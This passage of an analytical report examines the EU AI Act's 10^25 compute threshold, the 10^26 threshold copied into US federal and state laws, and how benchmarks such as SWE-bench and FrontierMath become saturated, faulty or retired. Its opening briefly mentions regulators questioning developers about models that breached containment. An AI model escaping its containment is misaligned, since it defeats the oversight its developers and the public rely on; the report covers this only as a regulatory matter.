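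The Commission appointed the members of the scientific panel in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the topics they discussed on 23 November: model evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The compute threshold is not on that list. The panel had also contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The panel understandably started there, since those companies' most advanced models would almost certainly be above any threshold proposed so far.

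Neither the consolidated article nor the Commission's November account mentions a delegated act changing the number or a decision designating a particular model. Either may still exist, because the consolidated text stops in July and the November page is only a news item about a meeting. Compliance blogs are not reliable on this question. A delegated act would appear in the EU's Official Journal, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a claim that cites neither deserves little weight. Unless such a record turns up, the threshold remains a weakened measure.

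### Rules that build on the number

The Commission has also used the threshold to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Its July 2025 guidelines set the test at a third of the original model's training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's figure, and that model has systemic risk, the guidelines substitute a third of the Article 51 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The drift in the main threshold therefore affects this test. For an undisclosed model trained with 9.1 × 10^26 operations, a third of the actual compute would be about 3 × 10^26, which is 91 times the substitute. A company that used 10^25 operations to modify that model would add only about 1% to its compute, yet would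 count as the provider of a new model. If the developer had disclosed the figure, the company would be far below the one-third threshold.

The error is on the cautious side, but it makes a company's duties depend on how secretive its supplier is. Raising the main threshold to 10^26 and keeping the same fraction would reduce the gap from 91-fold to about 9-fold, and disclosing the original model's compute would remove it.

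Under the guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller or more efficient variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it was made from met the test. This rule offsets some of the weakness of compute as a measure without changing any threshold, because a developer can't escape the general duties merely by shrinking a model. The safety commitments in the EU's code of practice also depend indirectly on the 10^25 threshold, since they apply to providers of models with systemic risk.

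These links make the threshold harder to change, though probably only slightly, because the Commission wrote the guidelines and can revise them together with the threshold. But companies that have copied 10^25 into contracts and compliance checklists, as the port authority copied the crane board's 70, may keep using it after the law has changed.

### Why the number is still there

The Commission left the threshold unchanged even though it could have acted alone, governments and experts had urged it to, and a study for its own scientific service had recommended a specific new number. This may be because people wanted different things from a revision. France and Germany wanted relief for local firms, while better algorithms gave anyone worried about capability a reason to lower the threshold. Leaving the number alone avoids choosing between these aims. Inertia may explain this less well, since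 the Commission had made plans to brief member states about updating the threshold.

Anchoring may have affected the proposals more than it affected the lack of a decision. The JRC study's 10^26 is the next power of ten above the current threshold, but a threshold that had kept pace with the largest training runs for three years would be about nine times 10^26. Anchoring is only a possible explanation, because the study gives reasons for 10^26, including the number of models a regulator could examine.

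Legal predictability is a better reason to wait. Training runs typically take two to six months, and developers may plan several years ahead, so a sudden change could impose duties on a model already in training. However, this is mainly an argument against lowering the threshold without notice, since few developers would object if an unexpected increase freed them from duties. The Commission could also make changes predictable by announcing them in advance, and Erben and colleagues suggest publishing projected ranges for future thresholds.

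The best defence of 10^25 is that it only has to work as a first filter. If it catches too many models, their providers can contest the presumption, and if it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can designate it. Whether this is practical depends on how many models exceed the threshold. Suppose that 15 models belong in the class, that the provider of every other model above the threshold contests, and that each case takes one official three weeks. With 25 models above the threshold, one official could handle the ten cases in 30 weeks. With 2,007, the 1,992 cases would occupy about 130 officials for a year.

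The right to contest has limits even when there are few cases. Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training has begun. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove anything about the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. Because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, more providers near 10^25 will have good grounds to contest each year. If nearly all of them succeeded, the threshold would create paperwork without identifying much risk.

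Letting providers contest their classification also does nothing about capable models below the threshold, which become more likely as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would leave more of these models for the Commission to designate individually, which it can do only if it notices them. This is an advantage of keeping the threshold low, and it makes 10^25 a reasonable filter while only tens of models exceed it, though it would be much harder to defend if hundreds did.

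The filter argument is still hard to reconcile with Article 51(3), which requires thresholds that reflect the state of the art. The largest training runs may use 91 times as much compute as the threshold, so it does not reflect the state of the art in any ordinary sense. The Commission could argue that an update is not yet "necessary" because contesting and designation correct the threshold's errors. To support that argument, it would need to publish how many providers had contested the presumption, how many had succeeded, and how many models below the threshold its staff had examined.

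## The 10^26 compute threshold in American law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set an American compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by July 2026 three states had put 10^26 into their own laws, apparently by copying the number.

Drafters who think in powers of ten have few to choose from, so the matching figure does not prove copying. The wording of the laws and the reasons legislators gave are better evidence.

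### The federal rules

The order introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order gave no reason for either figure and did not specify which computation counted. Both figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting.

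In its last days, the Biden administration used 10^26 again in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to send many countries the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule.

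Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the same threshold in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, but the bill was not enacted. State legislatures have been more willing to adopt the threshold.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about three months after the order. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the version of June 2024. It covered two kinds of model:

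- a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices
- a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations

Training the most advanced models of the time had taken about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It also expected the threshold to become outdated. Models trained with 10^25 operations might become dangerous as methods improved, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and their paperwork might overwhelm the regulator.

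The cost test would have raised the effective threshold without any amendment. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations when the law starts, and the price of computing halves every two years. Four years later, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations costs only $50 million and falls outside the law. The committee pointed out that if cheap models of this size proved dangerous, only the legislature could change the cost test.

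A more serious objection to the fine-tuning test was that its threshold was too high. GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million used in the original training, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The bill nevertheless set its fine-tuning threshold at almost a third of the compute needed to train a covered model.

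Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that smaller models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He then convened the expert group that wrote the California report of June 2025. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone and suggest it may work best as an easy first filter. They also caution against generic tests of a company's size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

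Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, combines a compute test with a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report about each new frontier model. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish safety protocols and more detailed reports. The revenue test is narrower than the size tests the experts warned about, since it applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. But a small company with a very capable model still has lighter duties than a large one. In its findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged this problem and said that models from smaller companies may need further legislation.

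### The same number on a wider measure

SB 53 also changed what counts towards 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.)

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. SB 1047 would not have covered this model, because the initial training fell below 10^26 operations and the bill's fine-tuning test applied only to models it already covered. SB 53 applies because it counts both amounts, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

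The drafters therefore widened the measure but carried over the number, which makes the threshold stricter. A developer who uses a fifth of the total compute for later training, roughly as DeepSeek did for R1, now reaches the threshold with a main run of 8 × 10^25. If developers used half the total for later training, a main run of 5 × 10^25 would be enough. Even that change is small compared with the yearly growth in the size of training runs.

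### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The first version of New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a threshold of 10^26 operations combined with a computing cost above $100 million. A second test covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended definition drops both cost tests, so a distilled model that stays below 10^26 operations is no longer a frontier model.

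The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828* (2026), counts later training the same way California does. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that adds 10^24 operations to someone else's model of 2 × 10^26 does not become one. Under the European guidelines, by contrast, a company can become the provider of a new model by adding a third of the original compute.

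Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses compute as well as revenue, though it is sometimes described as a law about large companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, has the same 10^26 threshold, counting rule and $500 million test as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

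| State text, all with a 10^26 threshold | Added test | Training after the main run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Computing cost over $100 million | Separate test at 3 × 10^25 | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, first version | Computing cost over $100 million | Separate cost test for distillation | Replaced |
| SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Included in the total | In force |
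| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Included in the total | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Included in the total | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### Inherited or chosen afresh

SB 1047's drafters almost certainly worked from the executive order, since the two texts share three numbers and an unusual adverb. Both use the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Both also define a large computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

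The Assembly committee gave its own reasons for 10^26 and compared the figure with existing models and the European threshold. But it was explaining a number already in the bill, which is weaker support than a fresh study would have been. A fresh study might still have produced the same number, because in early 2024 10^26 was the lowest power of ten above the training compute of every existing model.

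By the time of SB 53, the same reasoning would have produced a higher threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in June 2025 that xAI had trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so a threshold ten times above the largest known model would have been about 4.6 × 10^27. In the Senate analysis, Wiener gives a different reason for 10^26, saying it limits the law to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced systems. That is a reason to set the threshold near the frontier, but it would support 3 × 10^26 just as well. The drafters had replaced the cost test and the counting rule but kept the number, so they probably inherited it.

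New York's amendment contains further signs of copying. Its findings repeat, almost word for word, the California report's sentence about "building a robust and transparent evidence environment". They also list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers, as Wiener had done for Californians when promoting SB 1047.

This borrowing was deliberate. Hochul said the amendments would bring New York closer to SB 53, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. However, the first version of New York's bill already had the 10^26 threshold, so the wish to match California explains only why legislators kept it.

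McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the executive order's. Illinois more likely took the number from the other states' laws, since the order had neither the revenue test nor the counting rule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes the Act as modelled in significant part on the laws of California and New York.

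### Who can change the number

Officials have lost power to change the threshold as it has moved from one legal text to the next. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to reset both compute thresholds by regulation, beginning in 2027. The original numbers would have stayed in force if the division had done nothing.

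SB 53 gives no official that power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, but the legislature can ignore its advice. Supporters quoted in the Senate analysis still say the Attorney General can change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the analysis's own summary of the bill does not include that power. Legislators had apparently replaced it with the yearly review.

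The other states' first reports are due later, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Each must include recommended updates to the law, "if any". At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would increase about 20-fold between California's first deadline and Illinois's.

The California department's deadline is so recent that having no recommendations in December 2026 would not be evidence of neglect. Unless the department finished its review very early, legislators in New York and Illinois adopted 10^26 without seeing it. Even a recommendation to keep the number would be useful, because 10^26 would then have a published justification based on current models. The review would be more convincing if the department first worked out which developers the law should cover, and only then compared the result with 10^26.

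### How many models are above it

Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed 10^26, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is almost certainly wrong to claim that no current model does, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. In 2024, the Assembly committee already put the leading models only one order of magnitude below the threshold. Epoch's estimate of Grok-3's training compute would have to be more than 4.6 times too high for that model to fall below it, whereas the two usual methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

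Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 45 and 148 models will exceed the 10^26 compute threshold by the end of 2028. The range depends on how long training runs keep growing.

For the state laws, the number of developers matters more than the number of models. A company that trains its fifth model above the threshold must publish another report, but it was already a frontier developer. If every AI company with revenue above $500 million eventually trains such a model, the compute threshold will no longer distinguish between them, and revenue alone will determine who has the fuller duties. The revenue figure may become outdated too, because New York's text does not adjust it for inflation. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year.

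### One number for three states

A developer can use one record of its compute to check whether it has passed the threshold in all three states. Bommasani and colleagues consider such harmonisation critical to reducing the compliance burden. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom encouraged harmonisation when he signed SB 53, which he called a blueprint for other states.

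This uniformity also makes the threshold harder to change. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer have duties there. But if the developer also operated in New York and Illinois, it would still have to do most of the same work. The first state to raise its threshold would give up the common test and save developers little work until the others followed.

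The three laws could refer to a figure that a single body keeps up to date, instead of each repeating a number. New York and Illinois already do something similar for incident reports, which developers may file under a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent. But a threshold set by another government can be withdrawn. If the states had pointed to the executive order, they would have lost their threshold when Trump revoked it. Copying the number avoided that risk but made the threshold harder to update.

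Using the same threshold everywhere also removes a source of evidence. If one state used 10^26 and another used 10^27, researchers could check whether the lower threshold uncovered risks that the higher one missed.

The strongest objection to the 10^26 threshold, which applies to any threshold on training compute, is that it leaves out the computation a model performs when people use it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) raises the possibility that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately requires only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are not measurements. But if they are roughly right, a state would have to lower its threshold 100-fold to catch the second model, and would then also catch many weak models.

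California's reviewers can address this, because they may recommend changes to the definitions as well as to the number. But counting computation at the time of use would make the law harder to apply, because that total depends on how many people use a model and what they ask. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for a widely used system this can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. Adding the two together would then mostly measure popularity. A limit on the computation behind a single answer would measure capability better, but regulators would need a way to check it, and users could get around it by splitting a task into several requests.

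## AI benchmarks after saturation, correction or retirement

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using one popular coding benchmark and recommended another, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. Benchmarks measure a model's abilities more directly than training compute does, but a fixed set of questions can contain errors, leak into training data or become too easy. Few benchmarks have an official pass mark. When a benchmark is revised, people tend to keep using the old version, or keep comparing results with earlier scores or human scores.

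### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues studied how many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that they cannot distinguish between the best models. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches to compare types such as English-only and multilingual tests. The final list had 60 benchmarks.

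The five-report rule favours benchmarks that developers kept using, because those they soon dropped would rarely qualify. The study can therefore estimate how many surviving benchmarks are saturated, but not how often developers abandon a benchmark once it saturates.

The study's saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

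index = exp(−R²)

The standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce on a test of that length. An index near 1 means that the real gap is small by comparison. For scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, the formula is:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m]

Normally m would be the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root by default, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise dominate. On a test of 1,000 questions, m is then only about 32, which makes a big difference:

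| Best and fifth-best score | Questions counted | Standard error | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | about 32 (default) | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.93 | very high |
| 92% and 90% | all 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.56 | 0.09 | low |
| 92% and 88% | about 32 (default) | 7.5 points | 0.53 | 0.75 | high |
| 92% and 88% | all 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.99 | 0.0001 | very low |

A benchmark counts as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. By that rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of 0.9 or more. The label depends on both the 0.7 cut-off and the uncertainty setting. Under the default setting, the benchmark in the third row of the table counts as saturated, although by ordinary statistics a four-point gap on 1,000 questions is very unlikely to be chance.

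To check how much the setting mattered, Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, and only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order from most to least saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of the exact share that are saturated.

The index uses the best score so far as the benchmark's ceiling, so a benchmark on which all the leading models score about 40% can get a high index. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated.

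Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 55% of those more than five years old were, compared with 43% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from the index's formula. With the default setting, scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.98 on a benchmark with 100 questions and 0.46 on one with 100,000.

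Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single benchmark would change that group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented problems, including wrong answers and leaked questions. These problems make a plateau in scores harder to interpret, because scores can stop rising either when models reach the limit of their ability or when the only questions left are ones no one can answer correctly.

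### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and the model has to write a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change does what the project's developers wanted without breaking anything else. Many of the original tests were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

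By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

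The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% for the whole benchmark.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions or answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks this affected. It stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until something better was available.

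If nobody could solve the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty from their descriptions, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July 2026. On all 500 problems, that is 480 solved, including at least 62 of the 82. The model may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too harsh, and the score alone doesn't show which.

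SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, after which OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since nobody examined the other 445 tasks in depth.

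Faults in Pro can lower or raise scores. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Counting the sound tasks is therefore not enough to convert an old cut-off on Pro, because a model might score lower or higher on the corrected version.

OpenAI was judging a test on which a competitor was ahead. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 80.3% on Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. The competitor's lead is a good reason for someone else to repeat the audit, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. OpenAI had also been willing to publish evidence of contamination in its own models.

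### FrontierMath's correction

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI runs it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of it. The hardest problems form a separate group called Tier 4.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that its own AI-assisted review of the benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked these findings, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Early human reviews had suggested errors in only about 1 in 20 problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website.

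| Benchmark | Who did the audit | What they examined | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with at least six engineers per problem | 138 difficult problems out of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, with AI agents and, separately, five engineers per task | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with AI assistance and human review | All 350 problems | 42% |

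These percentages don't rank the benchmarks by quality, because the auditors selected problems differently and had different ideas of a serious fault.

Correcting FrontierMath raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the correction, which is only just possible. A score of 35.4% on the old version's 48 private problems is 17 correct answers. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so a model that kept all 17 and gained all 12 would have 29 correct, or 71% of the 41 private problems that remain. Some of the increase probably came from chance differences between runs or from changed settings.

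For anyone with a cut-off on Tier 4, the size of the jump matters more than its cause. A company that had decided to review its safeguards when a model reached 50% would have to do so based on GPT-5.5's new score, but not its old one.

Epoch handled the change more carefully than most of the institutions discussed so far. According to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it kept the old version online, labeled "v1, old", and re-scored some earlier models on the corrected problems. Analysts can use the models scored on both versions to work out which new score corresponds to an old one.

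### Retired scores in later announcements

OpenAI formally replaced Verified, but only in its own reports. No one had the authority to stop other developers from using it, and those who continued were relying on a weakened measure.

R&D World's table lists five models, all released after OpenAI's February announcement. Anthropic's documents supplied a Verified score for all four of its models: 95.5% for Mythos 5, 95.0% for Fable 5, 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 88.6% for Opus 4.8. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is "NA". Four out of five is not an industry rate, because the table covers only two developers and two of Anthropic's entries are versions of one model. But it does suggest that OpenAI followed its own decision and its main competitor did not.

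Anthropic may have been continuing an established series. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report from before the retirement, already covers Verified, Pro and a multilingual version in one section. But the company seems to have given Verified less prominence over time. When Opus 4.7 was released in April 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026) summarised the model's coding ability with its score of 64.3% on Pro. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opened its performance section with two newer tests, Frontier-Bench and CursorBench.

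Other writers kept citing Verified after OpenAI retired it. Polinder, who works for a consultancy, gave Opus 5's 96.0% score on Verified in the opening sentence of an article about the model. The article appeared three days after the model's release and five months after the benchmark's retirement. CodingFleet's online tracker shows scores on Verified rising from 33.4% in March 2024 to 93.9% in June 2026, though it includes a warning about contamination. Verified did not exist in March 2024, so the first figure must come from a later test of an older model or from a different version of the benchmark. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

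A fuller count would cover every model that the main developers released after 23 February 2026. It would record whether each model's announcement or system card gave a Verified score, whether the score appeared in the headline results, and whether the document mentioned the faults. Announcements and system cards need separate columns, because a score in a long technical appendix influences fewer readers.

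The same scores also illustrate that saturation has little to do with validity. Across Opus 5 and the four Anthropic models in the table, the best Verified score is 96.0% and the fifth-best is 88.6%. These scores give a saturation index of 0.42 at the default setting, well below the 0.7 at which Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated. Verified can apparently still separate some recent models, but their scores might differ because of how much of the test each has memorized.

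### Comparisons across versions

A benchmark can keep the same name while its problems and test conditions change. Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified on 484 of the 500 problems because the others do not work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before moving to all 500. These omissions probably have little effect on scores. A larger change came in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded the tools and limits it gives models, and their scores improved significantly. Epoch re-tested key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

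FrontierMath had also changed before its correction. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens and re-tested only some recent, high-scoring models. Someone comparing scores from before and after that date could mistake the effect of the extra tokens for an improvement in the models.

Digital Applied compares models' scores of under 2% when FrontierMath launched in November 2024 with the best recent score of 88%, and calls the difference more than a fortyfold improvement. The early scores come from the old version of the easier tiers, and the 88% comes from the new version of Tier 4, which did not exist in 2024.

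The early models' 2% score can be roughly corrected by assuming that no model could get credit for the 43% of problems in the easier tiers that later proved faulty, and that the early models would have done as well on those problems, once corrected, as on the rest. Their score would then be about 3.5%. The best recent score on those tiers is 87%, so the improvement would be about 25-fold. Most of the progress remains after the correction, though part of it may come from the larger token budget.

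### Human scores as pass marks

People often judge a model by whether it beats a human score on the same benchmark, so the human score serves as an informal pass mark. That score can become outdated when the questions change, but measuring it again is expensive, which makes it tempting to reuse the old score.

In 2025, about 40 strong undergraduates and experts at a competition at MIT attempted 23 problems from FrontierMath's easier tiers, before the benchmark was corrected. They averaged 19% and together solved 35%. Digital Applied presents these figures as "the human bar" and concludes that the top models well exceed it, although the models' scores of about 87% are from the corrected version.

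If the 23 problems were typical, about 10 of them had errors. The group solved 8 of the 23, or 35%. If those 8 were all among the 13 sound problems, the group's score on the sound problems would be 62%. At the extreme, if the group would also have solved all 10 faulty problems after correction, its score would be 18 out of 23, or 78%. The models would still score higher, but by as little as 9 percentage points instead of 52.

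The correction could change whether a model closer to the human score appears to outperform people. A model that scored 30% on the old version, below the group's 35%, might score 52% on the corrected version without having improved.

Whether an old score can be corrected, for a human or a model, depends on the fault. In January 2026 Epoch found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch could re-mark the answers it had saved. The other was in the wording, so Epoch had to give the corrected problem to the better models again. The human answers from MIT could be re-marked where only the key was wrong, if someone kept them. But a person who spent an hour on a badly worded problem would have to return and try the corrected version.

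A human score is also a weak cut-off even without any revision. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation partly because researchers measure it inconsistently and often not at all. At MIT, the average and combined human scores were 16 points apart, and neither is obviously the right standard for one model with a large token budget.

### When an old benchmark is still useful

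The best reason to keep an old benchmark is to compare new models with old ones. Developers eventually withdraw old models, and nobody can then run them on a new test, so the old benchmark may be the only one with results for both. Continuing to use it also takes little work, because the software already exists. Both reasons apply to Pro as well as Verified. Dropping Pro would waste some of the work that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center built its own system for running Pro, fixed problems in the underlying software and put the results on a public dashboard.

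Reporting old and new tests together for a while also helps people translate between them. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, the scores Anthropic reported rose by 6.9 points on Verified and 11.1 points on Pro. A reader who knows only a model's Verified score can use such paired results to roughly estimate its Pro score, at least for models from the same developer.

However, contamination weakens the case for continuity. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more chances later models have had to learn its answers, so the same score may reflect less ability in a newer model. In a footnote about Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that some SWE-bench problems showed signs of memorisation, but said the model's lead over its predecessor remained after excluding them. That supports comparing two models from one company. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz points out that Anthropic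 still published the full 64.3% without identifying the suspect problems, and argues that readers can't compare it directly with GPT-5.5's 58.6%.

Old benchmarks also work as regression checks, which test whether a new version of a model has lost an ability the previous one had. A model that drops from 95% to 80% on Verified almost certainly has a fault, even if many of the problems are flawed. Small losses are harder to detect. With 500 problems and scores near 95%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 3 points, although comparing the two versions problem by problem would be more sensitive. A steady score is only weak reassurance, because a model could get worse at new programming tasks while still reproducing old fixes it had memorized.

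Akhtar and colleagues recommend that the makers of a benchmark decide in advance when they will revise or retire it. The plan could specify which uses end at that point, so a developer may still use a test that can no longer rank the best models as a private check for faults. A developer doesn't need to publish the score for this purpose or compare it with anyone else's.

### From a reported score to a decision

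Continued reporting of a score does not show that anyone based a decision on it. Anthropic may have published its Verified results for completeness and used other evidence to decide what to release. Consistent with this, Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5 (*System Card*, 2026), although Opus 5's Verified score is one point higher. This is weak evidence, because one point is only five problems and the judgement covers much more than coding.

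OpenAI says its evaluation results inform its decisions about deployment and safety, and gives this as one reason it audited Pro. But it doesn't identify a decision that a corrected score would have changed. Digital Applied also says that engineering teams choose models and justify budgets partly on benchmark results, but it doesn't give an example.

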